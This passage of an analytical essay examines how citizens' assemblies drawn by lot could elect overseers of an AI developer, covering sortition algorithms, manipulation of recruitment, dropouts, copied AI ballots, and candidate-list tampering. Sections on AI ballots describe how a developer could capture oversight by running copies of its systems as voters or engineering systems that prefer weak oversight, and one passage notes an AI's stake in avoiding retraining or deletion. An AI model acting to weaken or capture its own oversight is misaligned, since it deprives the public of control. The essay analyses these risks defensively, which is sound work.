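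De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) developed a simpler approach, called MaxEntropy, in *Maximally Random Sortition*. MaxEntropy makes every assembly that meets the trait quotas equally likely. Organisers could achieve this by drawing 100 names from the pool repeatedly until a draw met the quotas, but that would take far too long. The algorithm instead counts the valid assemblies efficiently and samples from them directly. It produced an assembly for 78 of 86 real selection problems. On the 47 problems where a full comparison was possible, the average results were as follows, where "Legacy" is an older method with no explicit fairness goal:

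| Algorithm | Lowest chance of selection | Highest chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Legacy | 2.1% | 87.6% |

Leximin is clearly better for the volunteers least likely to be chosen. But the standard versions of Leximin and Goldilocks choose from a fairly small set of assemblies, which can affect how well an assembly represents traits that nobody measured. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by deleting the quotas for one category, such as age, and checking how often each algorithm still met them. In many cases the standard algorithms had no chance of doing so. MaxEntropy always has some chance, because it can select any valid assembly.

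Attitudes to AI developers could easily be an unmeasured trait of this kind. De Azevedo and Gölz's compromise keeps each volunteer's chance of selection close to what Leximin would give but spreads the lottery over many more possible assemblies. It seems the best choice where it is practical, though it worked within the time limit on only 48 of the 86 problems.

### Drawing people by similarity

Another approach replaces the list of traits with a measure of distance between people. A small distance means that one person can represent the other well. The distance might combine age, education, region and survey answers. Mathematicians call a set of people with such distances a metric space.

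*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2025) adapts the core, which for approval ballots rules out coalitions that could use their fair share of seats to do better. In the adapted version, a group whose fair share is some number of places objects if it can name that many people who would represent every member more closely. How closely a person is represented depends on the distance to their q-th nearest representative, where q is the number of nearby representatives a person wants. The α-approximate core allows an objection only if every member would get more than α times closer.

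Their algorithm, Fair Greedy Capture, works like this when q is 1, the population is n and the assembly has k places:

1. Start a circle around every person and expand all the circles at the same speed.
2. When a circle contains n/k people who are not yet in a group, make them a group and choose one of them at random.
3. Set that group aside and keep expanding the circles until all the places are full.

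Suppose nine people score how much risk from AI they would accept, and organisers want to select three of them. Two people score 0, one scores 1, three score 10 and three score 11. Each group needs three people and supplies one member. The three people at 10 and the three at 11 form groups immediately. The people at 0, 0 and 1 form the last group when the circles reach a radius of 1. Everyone has a one-in-three chance of being selected. A simple lottery gives everyone the same chance, but in 24% of draws it selects none of the three people at 11.

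Fair Greedy Capture always gives an assembly within a factor of six of the core, and no lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of selection can guarantee a factor below two. Six is a loose guarantee, because on a ten-point scale of attitudes to risk, a group that could have had a representative one point away might get one six points away. A simple lottery comes within a constant factor only on average over many draws, so a single draw can still produce an unrepresentative assembly.

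*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* also compares the two methods on US census records and British data from the European Social Survey. Simple lotteries did about as well as Fair Greedy Capture when people wanted many nearby representatives. When one or a few were enough, simple lotteries could miss a large group of very similar people, which Fair Greedy Capture is designed to prevent.

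Whether an assembly passes the test depends on how the distance between people is measured. An all-male assembly can pass if each woman is close enough to a man on the other traits. Distances based on age and region would not protect people who distrust AI companies. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides which kinds of representation count, and organisers should publish it before anyone volunteers.

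Whether a lottery does well also depends on the standard used to judge the assembly. In *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?*, Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues (2022) used the total distance between people and their representatives. They proved that when q is at most half the number of places, no lottery that gives people nearly equal chances can guarantee a good result. If one person is very unlike everyone else, including them might remove almost all the distance, but a fair lottery would nearly always leave them out. The core avoids this problem because one person is too small a group to claim a place.

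### Rotating assemblies

If a new assembly chooses overseers each term, groups too small for a place in one assembly can take turns. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council with rotating panels since 2019. Kalaycı and Micha give an example with four places, in which one group is half the population, another is a quarter, and two are an eighth each. The two smallest groups cannot both have a place in the same assembly, but they can alternate.

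For assemblies of equal size, one method draws all the members at once. To fill five assemblies of 100, organisers would select 500 people with Fair Greedy Capture and sort them into 100 groups of five similar people. Each assembly would then get one person at random from each group. This keeps everyone's chance of selection equal and makes both the full 500 and each assembly representative within a constant factor. However, some members would have to wait several terms to serve, which would give a developer time to find and lobby them if their names leaked.

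The guarantee rests on a theorem about drawing a small panel from a larger one. A panel represents a population within a factor β if, for every group that is large enough to deserve q places and whose members are at most r apart, at least q panel members are within βr of someone in the group. If a large panel represents the population within a factor α, and a smaller panel represents the large panel within a factor β, then the smaller panel also represents the population within a constant factor, provided that its size divides the large panel's size exactly.

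To see how the proof works, suppose that organisers draw 100 people and then 5 of those 100. Take a group that makes up a fifth of the population, no two of whom are more than r apart. The group deserves 20 of the 100 places, so at least 20 members of the large panel are within αr of someone in the group. Those 20 are therefore at most (2α + 1)r from one another. They are also a fifth of the large panel, so they deserve one of the five places, and someone on the small panel must be within β(2α + 1)r of one of them.

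Kalaycı and Micha state the resulting factor as 2αβ + β, which gives 26 for each rotating assembly. But in their last step they measure distance from members of the large panel, while the condition requires distance from the original group. Including the extra αr raises the factor to 2αβ + α + β, or 32, which is a weaker guarantee but still a constant.

If the sizes do not divide exactly, the guarantee can fail completely. In the example with nine people, suppose organisers first draw four, with scores of 0, 1, 10 and 11. This panel represents the nine perfectly by the theorem's condition. They then draw three of the four. One person is less than a third of four, so the person at 11 has no claim to a place, and the panel of 0, 1 and 10 passes. But the three people at 11 are a third of the original population and deserve one of the three places. Their scores are identical, so r is zero, and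 no multiple of it is large enough to reach the person at 10.

The same problem could arise if an assembly of 100 sends a smaller group to interview candidates. A group of 20 or 25 can inherit the assembly's representativeness if organisers choose it proportionally, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a group of 30.

A stricter goal is to make each assembly representative and also keep the combined membership of all assemblies so far representative. The best guarantee Kalaycı and Micha found is a factor that grows roughly as 4 to the power of the number of assemblies. With five assemblies the factor is about 1,024, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. They achieve a constant factor when only the combined membership must be representative, but left open whether one is possible when each assembly must be representative too.

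### From a representative assembly to an elected board

The assembly elects the overseers from a list of other people, not from its own members, and Kalaycı and Micha prove nothing about such elections. The rounding problem still arises. Suppose the camps are separate and the draw gives each camp at least its share of places, rounded down. In an assembly of 100 that elects five overseers, a camp with 20% of the public gets 20 members, which is a full quota. In an assembly of 101, both the camp's share and the quota are 20.2, so the draw may give the camp only 20 members, and the guarantee is lost. The size of the assembly should therefore be a multiple of the number of seats on the board.

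Distances carry over only under stronger conditions. In *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation*, Kalayci and Kempe (2026) studied the expanding approvals rule. They found that it meets several standards of representation on a metric space within a constant factor, even though it uses only ranked ballots and not the distances themselves. Combining this result with the argument about panels suggests a guarantee for elected boards that appears in neither paper. If a representative assembly ranks candidates by closeness, and the list includes enough candidates close to a group of citizens, the board should include people fairly close to that group.

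Both conditions could easily fail. Two people of the same age, region and education may want very different overseers, and deliberation can lead people who began with similar views to disagree. Then, even if the assembly matched the public on every measured trait and the board was proportional to the members' ballots, a fifth of the public could have no overseer it would have chosen.

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* measures how well a panel's decision serves the whole population using distortion, which compares the panel's choice with the best one available. Under a simple lottery, the panel needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of options to get almost the best possible distortion. If each possible board counts as an option, seven candidates for five seats give 21 options and thirty candidates give 142,506. The logarithm of the second number is only about four times that of the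 first, so a long list of candidates does not require a huge assembly. But a decision that is good for the population overall can still be bad for a minority, so low distortion does not replace proportionality.

Rotation also helps small groups less on a board than in the assembly. A group that makes up 10% of the public has a fair claim to one of the ten seats filled over two terms. But if each assembly votes separately, the group falls short of a quota both times, and the axioms never guarantee it a seat. Giving such groups a turn would require a voting rule that takes the previous board into account.

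### Misreported traits and outside influence

Volunteers usually report their own traits, and nobody can check whether someone distrusts AI companies. People with traits that are rare among volunteers have a better chance of selection, so volunteers can gain by lying. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 volunteers distrust the companies, and organisers reserve 20 of the 100 places for them. If everyone answers honestly, a sceptic has a 40% chance of a place, while anyone else has about 8%.

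If a developer persuades 20 other volunteers to pose as sceptics, and the lottery treats all 70 equally, the impostors will take 5.7 of the 20 places on average, leaving 14.3 for the real sceptics. The published totals would still show 20 sceptics, but the real ones would fall short of a quota and of the 17 members at which PAV guarantees them a seat.

Leximin is especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. To raise the lowest chances, it can make selection certain for someone with a rare and useful combination of traits, so a volunteer who guesses the right combination can secure a place. Minimax, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, is the most resistant of the older methods, but it often gives many volunteers no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan prove that under Goldilocks, if the pool of n volunteers contains many people with each combination of traits, c people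 working together can raise one member's chance by at most on the order of √c/n. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that MaxEntropy also resists manipulation as well as possible, under somewhat different assumptions.

These results favour a large pool and an algorithm other than Leximin when the stakes are high. Organisers could also drop the trait quota for distrust, which would remove the reason to lie about distrust. But then sceptics who volunteer less often would be underrepresented from the start. Keeping the quota seems better if the pool is large, because invitations are random and a developer would struggle to find willing impostors among the people who received one.

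That protection depends on honest recruitment. In 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections instead of the proper procedure, and opponents of its recommendations used this to question the assembly's fairness. A developer could also distort recruitment by influencing a recruitment firm, or more subtly by offering its own staff paid leave to take part.

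*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies (2025)* examines the first stage of selection, choosing which towns receive invitations. It uses data from the German Citizens' Assembly on Nutrition, for which organisers selected municipalities separately within 42 subgroups. If officials could choose the towns freely, they might favour places where a developer is a large employer. A fixed, random procedure would remove that opportunity.

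Organisers can make the final draw transparent by publishing an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 valid assemblies and picking one with a lottery machine. Volunteers can check their own chances by counting the assemblies that include them. This procedure shows that nobody rigged the final draw, but it cannot reveal impostors or improper recruitment, because these problems arise before the list exists.

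### Dropouts and their replacements

Some members drop out after the draw, often just before the first meeting. This would matter little if every group lost members at the same rate, because the quota of voters would shrink too. But *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between groups across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Members were more likely to drop out if they were young, Indigenous or from a racial minority, had the least schooling, or lacked stable housing.

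Suppose a camp of 20 loses four members while the other 80 also lose four. The assembly now has 92 members and a quota of 18.4, but the camp has only 16. To prevent this, organisers usually choose alternates in advance. Some select a complete second assembly, which is expensive because they have to pay everyone who attends the first day.

Assos and colleagues use past records to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their algorithm simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and chooses the alternates who best restore the trait quotas on average. In three US assemblies, when the estimates were correct, a set of alternates half the size of the assembly worked as well as having the entire pool available. For the dropouts that actually happened, a version of the algorithm that assumed equal dropout rates did best in two of the three assemblies, probably because the estimates were poor,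 though one of those two had only a single dropout.

The method also assumes that members drop out independently. For an assembly on AI, a threat of legal action or an online campaign against critics could drive away many sceptics at once. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) gives an algorithm for such cases. It selects a slightly different assembly from the start, designed to stay representative under the worst pattern of dropouts consistent with rough estimates. Dropouts can be linked in any way, but the expected total must match the estimates. Preparing for too much error did more harm than preparing for too little, so organisers should not simply prepare for the largest possible error.

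Replacing dropouts creates another way into the assembly. Assos and colleagues warn that their algorithm picks alternates without randomness, so someone who can predict its choice could misreport traits to become an alternate. Gambhir and colleagues let organisers set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer. Narrowing these limits makes the assembly less robust to dropouts at a roughly steady rate. When a developer has a lot to gain from planting a member, a firm maximum is probably worth the lost robustness, provided organisers keep enough sceptics in the assembly that a few could leave.

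## When AI systems cast ballots

To plant a member in the assembly, a developer has to find a person who will volunteer, win the draw and turn up, but if AI systems may cast ballots, the developer can add a voter by running another copy of a program. How much this matters depends on whose choice an AI system's ballot records, and there are three cases.

In one case, an AI delegate votes on behalf of a particular person. Its ballot replaces that person's, so the number of ballots stays the same. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) considers this for people who own shares through mutual funds, whose managers now cast the votes with little knowledge of what those people want. In a second case, one operator runs many copies of a system, and each copy casts a ballot without representing a separate person. In a third, an AI system votes in its own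 right, on the ground that it has interests of its own.

### How many seats copied ballots can win

Let h people vote for k seats, and let an operator add x identical ballots. The quota rises to (h + x)/k, because it depends on the total number of ballots. The copies have a claim to s seats once they number at least s quotas:

x ≥ s(h + x)/k, which rearranges to x ≥ sh/(k − s).

The only other condition is that the copies approve at least s candidates on the list. Proportionality axioms give guarantees to large groups that agree, and identical ballots agree perfectly. PJR and EJR give a bloc of identical ballots the same guarantee, because all its ballots approve the same winners. A human group of the same size often has a weaker claim, since its members' approvals differ.

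With 100 people and five seats, 25 copies secure one seat and 150 secure three, a majority of the board. Adding just 25 copies also raises the quota from 20 to 25, so the twenty members who favour c1 and c2 lose their guarantee, although no member has changed their mind.

Once the copies reach these numbers, every rule that satisfies the axioms must give them their seats. Under PAV, fewer copies are enough. The swap argument used earlier shows that PAV elects s of the bloc's candidates whenever x is greater than sh/(k + 1 − s), however the people vote. If the people split into camps of fifty, thirty and twenty and the copies back their own candidates, even fewer copies are enough.

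| Seats for the copies | Copies needed under the axioms | Copies needed under PAV, however people vote | Copies needed under PAV against camps of 50, 30 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| 2 | 67 | 51 | 41 |
| 3 | 150 | 101 | 76 |
| 4 | 400 | 201 | 121 |
| 5 | No number is enough | 501 | 251 |

In the last column, 76 copies outvote 100 people on the board because the people disagree with one another. The twenty lose their guarantee before they lose their seat. With 25 copies, PAV still elects c1, and the copies' candidate replaces a3. With 41 copies, the operator wins a second seat and c1 is no longer elected.

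Enlarging the assembly is a poor defence. Going from 100 people to 1,000 raises the number of copies the operator needs for a guaranteed seat from 25 to 250, but the extra copies cost little to run, while recruiting and paying 900 more citizens is expensive.

### Why support monotonicity makes copying safer

Support monotonicity guarantees that extra approvals for a winner will not unseat that winner, whether they come from honest members or from copies of an AI system run by one operator. Under PAV, this holds even when a new voter approves several winners and nobody else, because the new ballot adds at least as much to the winning committee's score as to any other committee's, as Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus show. A developer that likes the expected result can therefore add ballots for the expected winners without risking that result.

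Suppose that six of the fifty members who trust engineers from industry lose that trust for good reasons and approve nobody. Electing a3 would then add 44 × ⅓, or about 14.7, to the PAV score, while electing b2 would add 15, so b2 takes the seat. If a program casts six copied ballots for a1, a2 and a3, it replaces the support that the six members withdrew, and a3 regains the seat.

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus defend the strong version of monotonicity for elections meant to find the best candidates. They argue that if voters already rate a candidate among the best, further support should keep that candidate among the winners. This makes sense if each new supporter has formed a judgement. If the new supporters are AI systems built by the company under oversight, their approvals show only what the company wants, but a monotone rule still counts them.

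Some proportional rules fail even the single-candidate version of the axiom. The Method of Equal Shares is one, and *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) treats this failure as a serious argument against it. An operator who can estimate the other ballots can run the count in advance and add copies only where they help, so the chance that copied ballots might backfire is not a good reason to prefer the method. Honest members would bear most of the risk, because few of them would run the count in advance.

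### Voting rules that resist false identities

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting more than once. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study the simplest form of cheating, in which someone refreshes a web page and submits the same vote again, much as an operator running copies of an AI system would. They combine false-name-proofness with participation, the condition that nobody does better by not voting.

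When voters rank all outcomes without ties, false-name-proofness and participation together mean that a repeated ballot can never change the result. False-name-proofness requires that a voter like the result without the repeat at least as much as the result with it. Participation requires that a second voter with the same preferences like the result with the repeat at least as much as the result without it. Since there are no ties, the two results must be the same. The rule can therefore depend on which ballots people cast, but not on how many people cast each one.

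Proportionality depends on those numbers, so a conflict is to be expected, although Bonifacio and Fioravanti do not discuss it. A small example proves that the conflict exists. If six people fill five seats and each approves a different candidate, at least one person's candidate must lose. If that person votes twice, there are seven ballots and the quota is 1.4. The two identical ballots exceed the quota, so justified representation requires their candidate to win, and the person gains by voting twice.

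Therefore, no rule that satisfies even JR can be false-name-proof. A lottery over proportional committees is not false-name-proof either, because one of the six people must have less than a 100% chance of getting a representative and can guarantee one by casting a second ballot.

The rules that do resist false identities give up a great deal:

- Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters may rank the options in any order, no rule can meet both of their conditions and also treat all options alike. It has to favour some option in advance.
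- When a voter's opinion of one candidate never depends on who else wins, two simple rules work. A candidate wins with a single vote, or only with everyone's. In the 100-member example, the first rule elects all seven candidates and the second elects none, so neither can fill a board of five.
- Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, allows lotteries and requires equal treatment of the options. Every such rule picks an option at random, or draws two at random and follows the voters only if they unanimously prefer the same one. Otherwise it tosses a coin. If at least one voter disagrees with the rest about every pair, each option has the same chance whatever the other 99 want.

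These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) show in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that if extra votes have a cost, a false-name-proof rule for two options can choose the majority's favourite almost every time in a large electorate. But running another copy of an AI system costs a developer very little, so organisers would have to create the cost themselves, for example by demanding proof of identity.

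Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) take a less drastic approach in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, adding imaginary votes for the status quo. A "sybil" is a fake or duplicate voter. In one example, three honest voters favour the status quo, but two stay at home and two sybils outvote the third. Adding two imaginary votes for the status quo restores the result the honest voters want.

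Guarding against fake ballots makes change harder. Suppose the 100 members vote on whether to replace the current overseers with a new slate, and organisers fear up to f fake ballots. To be sure that a majority of real people favour the change, they must require more than 50 + f votes for it. If f is 40 and all 40 fakes oppose the new slate, it needs votes from 91 of the 100 people. If f is 50 and all the fakes oppose it, it fails even if all 100 people vote for it. Those 50 fakes would be a third of all the ballots, which matches the limit reported in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017).

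Whether this is a good defence depends on the status quo. If citizens have already chosen a board, it would protect that board from a hostile takeover. But if no board exists yet, the status quo is a developer without overseers, and the developer could use its fake ballots to keep things that way.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Some people might also welcome AI ballots for the information they provide about candidates. But if 25 capable systems are copies of one another, their agreement that a candidate is competent may provide hardly more information than one system's judgment.

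In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. Agents reported on synthetic documents, and a formula combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the range it produced contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports based on the same source, that fell to 26.3%, because each report narrowed the range without adding evidence. When Bara kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate sources to 16, the problem disappeared.

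Rereading a source can still help a little, since one agent may notice what another missed, but copies tend to miss the same things. The errors of repeated readings had a correlation of 0.719. If m readers have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, they are equivalent to m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent readers. At that correlation, 25 copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent readers, and adding more copies never raises the figure above 1.4.

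Spotting copies by their similarity does not work well either. Bara tried a method that groups similar reports. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the average number of groups by 1.425, but a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by only 0.040. Bara also proves that it is generally impossible to tell from reports alone whether agents copied one another or reached the same view independently. Approval ballots contain even less information than reports. In the example, fifty people submit identical ballots for a1, a2 and a3, and fifty copies of a program could do the same.

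Discounting those fifty people's ballots because they agree would be wrong, even if they had all read the same newspaper. A citizen's ballot is partly a judgement about the candidates and partly a claim to representation, and each of the fifty has a separate claim. Copies of an AI system controlled by one operator add little to the judgement, and the only claim to representation behind them is the operator's.

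Members should ask AI advisers what evidence their assessments are based on, and give little weight to how many advisers agree. An audit of a candidate's past work and an interview with former colleagues are two separate pieces of evidence, even if the same system summarises both.

### Four ways to limit AI ballots

The simplest remedy is to let only people vote. With 100 human ballots the quota is 20 again, and every guarantee in the earlier theorems applies. An assembly drawn by lot is well placed to enforce this, because organisers know each member's name and can check identities at the door. Filling in their own ballots adds little work for members, who have already spent weeks hearing evidence.

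This rule cannot stop members from taking advice. If twenty of them ask the same chatbot whom to approve and copy its answer, they form a full quota, just as twenty copied ballots would. But each of them can ignore the advice, hear other members criticise it or ask a rival company's system. Voting privately on paper, some time after the last session with an AI system, would make that easier.

Proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being, is the equivalent of an identity check for online votes. An assembly that meets in person hardly needs it, but the stages around the assembly might. For example, Frazier's plan accepts public submissions with 100,000 signatures, and a developer with enough fake accounts could supply those signatures. The credential limits how many times a person can sign, but people can still sell or lend theirs, and it does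 not show who composed the answer.

The tools for identifying AI agents are also immature. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only 2 of 13 standards written directly for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain had been finalized.

A third option is to admit AI ballots but cap their total weight. If the cap is 20, for example, 100 AI ballots count for 0.2 each and 1,000 count for 0.02, so making more copies does not increase the total. With 100 people and five seats, the axioms do not guarantee the AI ballots a seat of their own if the cap is below 25.

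That threshold is less safe than it looks. If the AI ballots have a total weight of w, the quota is (100 + w)/5. A bloc that includes all the AI ballots needs 20 − 0.8w people to reach it, so each unit of AI weight reduces the number of people needed by 0.8.

| Total weight of AI ballots | Smallest group of people with a guaranteed seat | People needed alongside the AI ballots for a guaranteed seat |
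|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 21 | 16 |
| 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 24 | 25 | 1 |

With a cap of 24, the AI bloc needs only one sympathetic member to be guaranteed a seat, while the twenty members who favour c1 and c2 have no guarantee. Any positive cap removes their guarantee, because they make up exactly one quota. PAV requires even less weight from the AI bloc, since it gives a seat to any bloc with a weight above 20, and in the example 17 is enough.

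A cap on the total weight of AI ballots also gives the most weight to the operator with the most copies, unless each operator has a cap too. A cap works only if organisers can tell which ballots come from AI systems. If they can, they could instead leave those ballots out of the count and publish them as advice.

The last remedy allows one delegate per verified person. This keeps the quota at 20 and stops an operator from adding voters, so it is much better than open voting by AI systems. It might suit a large consultation in which most people would otherwise not take part. In a similar result for human delegates, Meir and colleagues find that the status quo needs less protection against fakes when a few active voters, chosen at random, also vote for the inactive people whose views are closest to theirs.

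The danger is that many delegates make the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 delegates has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a developer's favourite. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least 20 do so is about 0.2%. If all 100 run on one model and the fault is in the model, there is a 10% chance that all 100 ballots are wrong. Experiments can measure how alike delegates are. A developer that supplies the delegates could also change their behaviour with an update just before the vote.

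Organisers could freeze the software in advance, use models from several companies and require each person to approve the final ballot. Personal approval is the most valuable of these safeguards, but checking a ballot carefully takes most of the effort of voting. For an assembly of 100, it therefore seems best to let people cast all the ballots and to use AI systems only as advisers.

### Whether AI systems could deserve a vote

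So far the AI systems have been tools, and leaving out their ballots wrongs nobody. That would change if some of them had interests that mattered for their own sake. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from two principles of non-discrimination. If two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came to exist should affect their moral status. Under these principles, an AI system sufficiently like a human mind in function and conscious experience would have the same moral status as a human.

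Such a system might have a strong interest in who oversees its developer, because overseers could influence whether the company may retrain it, delete it or run thousands of copies of it. In a democracy, people with so much at stake would normally expect a say.

But a digital mind can multiply far faster than people can. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the legal scholar Calo called this difficulty the "Copy or Vote Paradox". A machine that everyone accepts as self-aware claims the right to reproduce by copying itself, and its copies then ask for the vote. Granting both rights would overwhelm the political system, so Calo asked which one the machine should lose. Calo doubted that such machines were coming and used the case mainly to show how hard it would be to settle their legal status. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised the same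 question about human minds uploaded to computers.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that ordinary democratic principles would give digital minds political control, including control over property rights, once they formed an overwhelming majority. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two claims, that one digital mind might benefit more from resources than one human, and that digital minds might simply outnumber humans. Only the second matters for voting, because an election with one vote each ignores how much any voter stands to gain. Copying would therefore cause the same problem even if no AI system mattered more than a person.

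In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one vote each or regulate how such minds are made. They suggest that the law could restrict copying. It could also limit the political power of illegally made copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them. Closely related copies might hold some rights jointly.

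Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits on AI systems by asking what people would accept for themselves. A rule for machines is easier to defend if humans would accept it too. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably regulate reproduction. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would probably change to stop anyone from winning an election by paying for the most duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might have to share their own vote with their duplicates.

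Vote-sharing would keep an operator from winning seats by making copies, since 150 copies would together have the weight of one ballot, far short of a seat. But it treats the copies as one voter forever, even though they may diverge. Two copies that spend ten years doing different work could come to disagree as much as two siblings do, and each could reasonably object to sharing a vote. But if copies gain separate votes by diverging, an operator has a reason to make them diverge just enough to qualify.

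It is also unclear what should count as one voter. An AI company may run one trained model in millions of conversations at once, and the voter could be the model, each running copy or each conversation. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because it adapts human rights to beings that may not fit the concepts behind those rights. If that is right, "one vote each" may have no clear meaning for AI systems, and adjusting the weight of their votes would not help.

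Choosing overseers raises a further difficulty of its own, because a developer shapes what its systems want and could build voters who sincerely prefer weak oversight. Verifying that such a system was conscious, unique and honest would not remove the problem. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences so that it will consent to an arrangement. They compare this with raising children, whom parents also try to influence. But parents have limited control and few children, whereas a developer could create the voters who choose its overseers, which no company has done before.

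This is a strong reason not to let a developer's systems vote on that developer's overseers, even if those systems deserve moral consideration. The assembly could protect their interests in other ways, such as hearing evidence about the welfare of AI systems or giving one overseer the duty of investigating it. Shulman and Bostrom would warn that people have often defended excluding a group from equal treatment with arguments that later generations rejected. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that it was not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems were conscious to some degree. A new assembly each term could review the evidence and reconsider the exclusion.

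## When developers shape the candidate list

Even if only people vote, a developer may still influence the election by influencing who stands. The earlier example of removing c1 and c2 showed that a board can satisfy the proportionality axioms even though part of the assembly wanted people who never reached the ballot.

### Striking names from the list

In the 100-member example, fifty members approve a1, a2 and a3, thirty approve b1 and b2, and twenty approve c1 and c2. Suppose a2 and a3 used to work for a rival company, and the developer persuades a vetting panel to strike both by arguing that they might pass on its trade secrets. Five candidates remain for five seats, so a1, b1, b2, c1 and c2 all win, and the fifty members who approved a1, a2 and a3 get only one of the five seats.

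With the full list, this board would fail EJR+. The fifty supporters of a2 make up two and a half quotas, so at least one of them should approve two winners, but each approves only one. A board can fail EJR+ only if the supporters of some losing candidate are underrepresented in this way. The shortened list has no losing candidates, so the board passes.

Only one board is possible in this extreme case, so it passes every usable axiom. In milder cases, the failure to detect a developer's influence comes from independence of losers, Dong and Peters' condition that a passing board must still pass after losing candidates leave the list. They reason that deleting losers cannot make the winners less proportional. EJR+ meets this condition because deleting losers can remove complaints but never create one. A developer that wants a particular board can therefore push to have any of the other candidates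 removed without risk of making that board fail.

An auditor who checks the board for EJR+ against the original list will detect the removal of a2 and a3 together, but not the removal of a3 alone. If the panel strikes only a3, PAV elects a1, a2, b1, b2 and c1. The fifty drop from three seats to two and lose their majority on the board. Under EJR+, fifty members can claim only two seats, so this board satisfies the axiom even when a3 is put back on the list.

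Here b2 wins the fifth seat only because a3 is not standing. *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) makes the general point that a candidate's strength under proportionality depends on which others are standing. A vetting panel that considers each candidate separately cannot see how its decisions affect who is elected to the board.

### Adding decoys

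The developer might regret striking a2 and a3, because a second seat then goes to someone who wants to stop risky training runs. It could do better by adding candidates. Suppose it encourages three retired executives, t1, t2 and t3, to stand. The fifty much prefer a1, a2 and a3 but find the newcomers tolerable, so they approve all six.

The board t1, t2, t3, b1 and c1 now satisfies EJR+, even though it includes none of the fifty's favourites. The fifty can claim two seats, and each of them approves three winners. The board is also in the core. The decoys are indistinguishable from a1, a2 and a3 on these ballots, so any test that treats all candidates alike must accept both sets or neither.

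PAV does not distinguish between them either. All 20 ways to choose three of the six tie for the highest score. If organisers break the tie at random, the decoys take half of the three seats on average. Changing a single ballot can also break the tie. If one of the thirty also approves the decoys, PAV elects all three decoys. If instead one of the fifty does not approve the decoys, a1, a2 and a3 win.

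The fifty could all protect themselves by leaving candidates they merely tolerate off their ballots, but this is risky. If a2 and a3 then withdrew, the fifty would win one seat instead of the three that honest ballots would have given them.

Working out whom to add is easy on this scale. *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2023) defines the general problem of whether someone can add people from a reserve to an existing list, up to a set limit, so that certain favoured candidates are sure to win. With 20 people in reserve and at most three additions, a laptop can try all 1,350 possibilities. Forecasting the ballots is harder, though a developer that supplied the assembly's AI advisers might do this rather well.

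### What clone axioms protect

Researchers have mostly studied this kind of manipulation through clones, meaning candidates whom voters treat as nearly the same. In 1934 a Democrat won the governorship of Oregon with 116,677 votes, while two Republicans, one of them running as an independent, split 182,442 votes between them. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, use this election to introduce independence of clones, an axiom that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. On ranked ballots, a set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Adding or removing a clone must not change whether one of the set wins, or whether any outsider wins. (Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.)

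When there is one seat to fill, STV satisfies the axiom. But the axiom leaves open which of the clones wins, and decoys exploit exactly that gap. An example from the same paper, with the candidates given occupations, has twelve members choosing among two engineers, a lawyer and an activist:

| Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Lawyer | Activist |
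| 2 | Engineer 2 | Engineer 1 | Lawyer | Activist |
| 4 | Lawyer | Activist | Engineer 2 | Engineer 1 |
| 3 | Activist | Engineer 2 | Engineer 1 | Lawyer |

If engineer 1 does not stand, engineer 2 wins under STV, because the activist is eliminated and the activist's three votes move to engineer 2. If engineer 1 stands, engineer 2 has only two first choices and is eliminated at once, and engineer 1 wins. An engineer wins either way, as independence of clones requires. But nine of the twelve prefer engineer 2, and a developer that favoured engineer 1 could get that person elected just by persuading them to stand.

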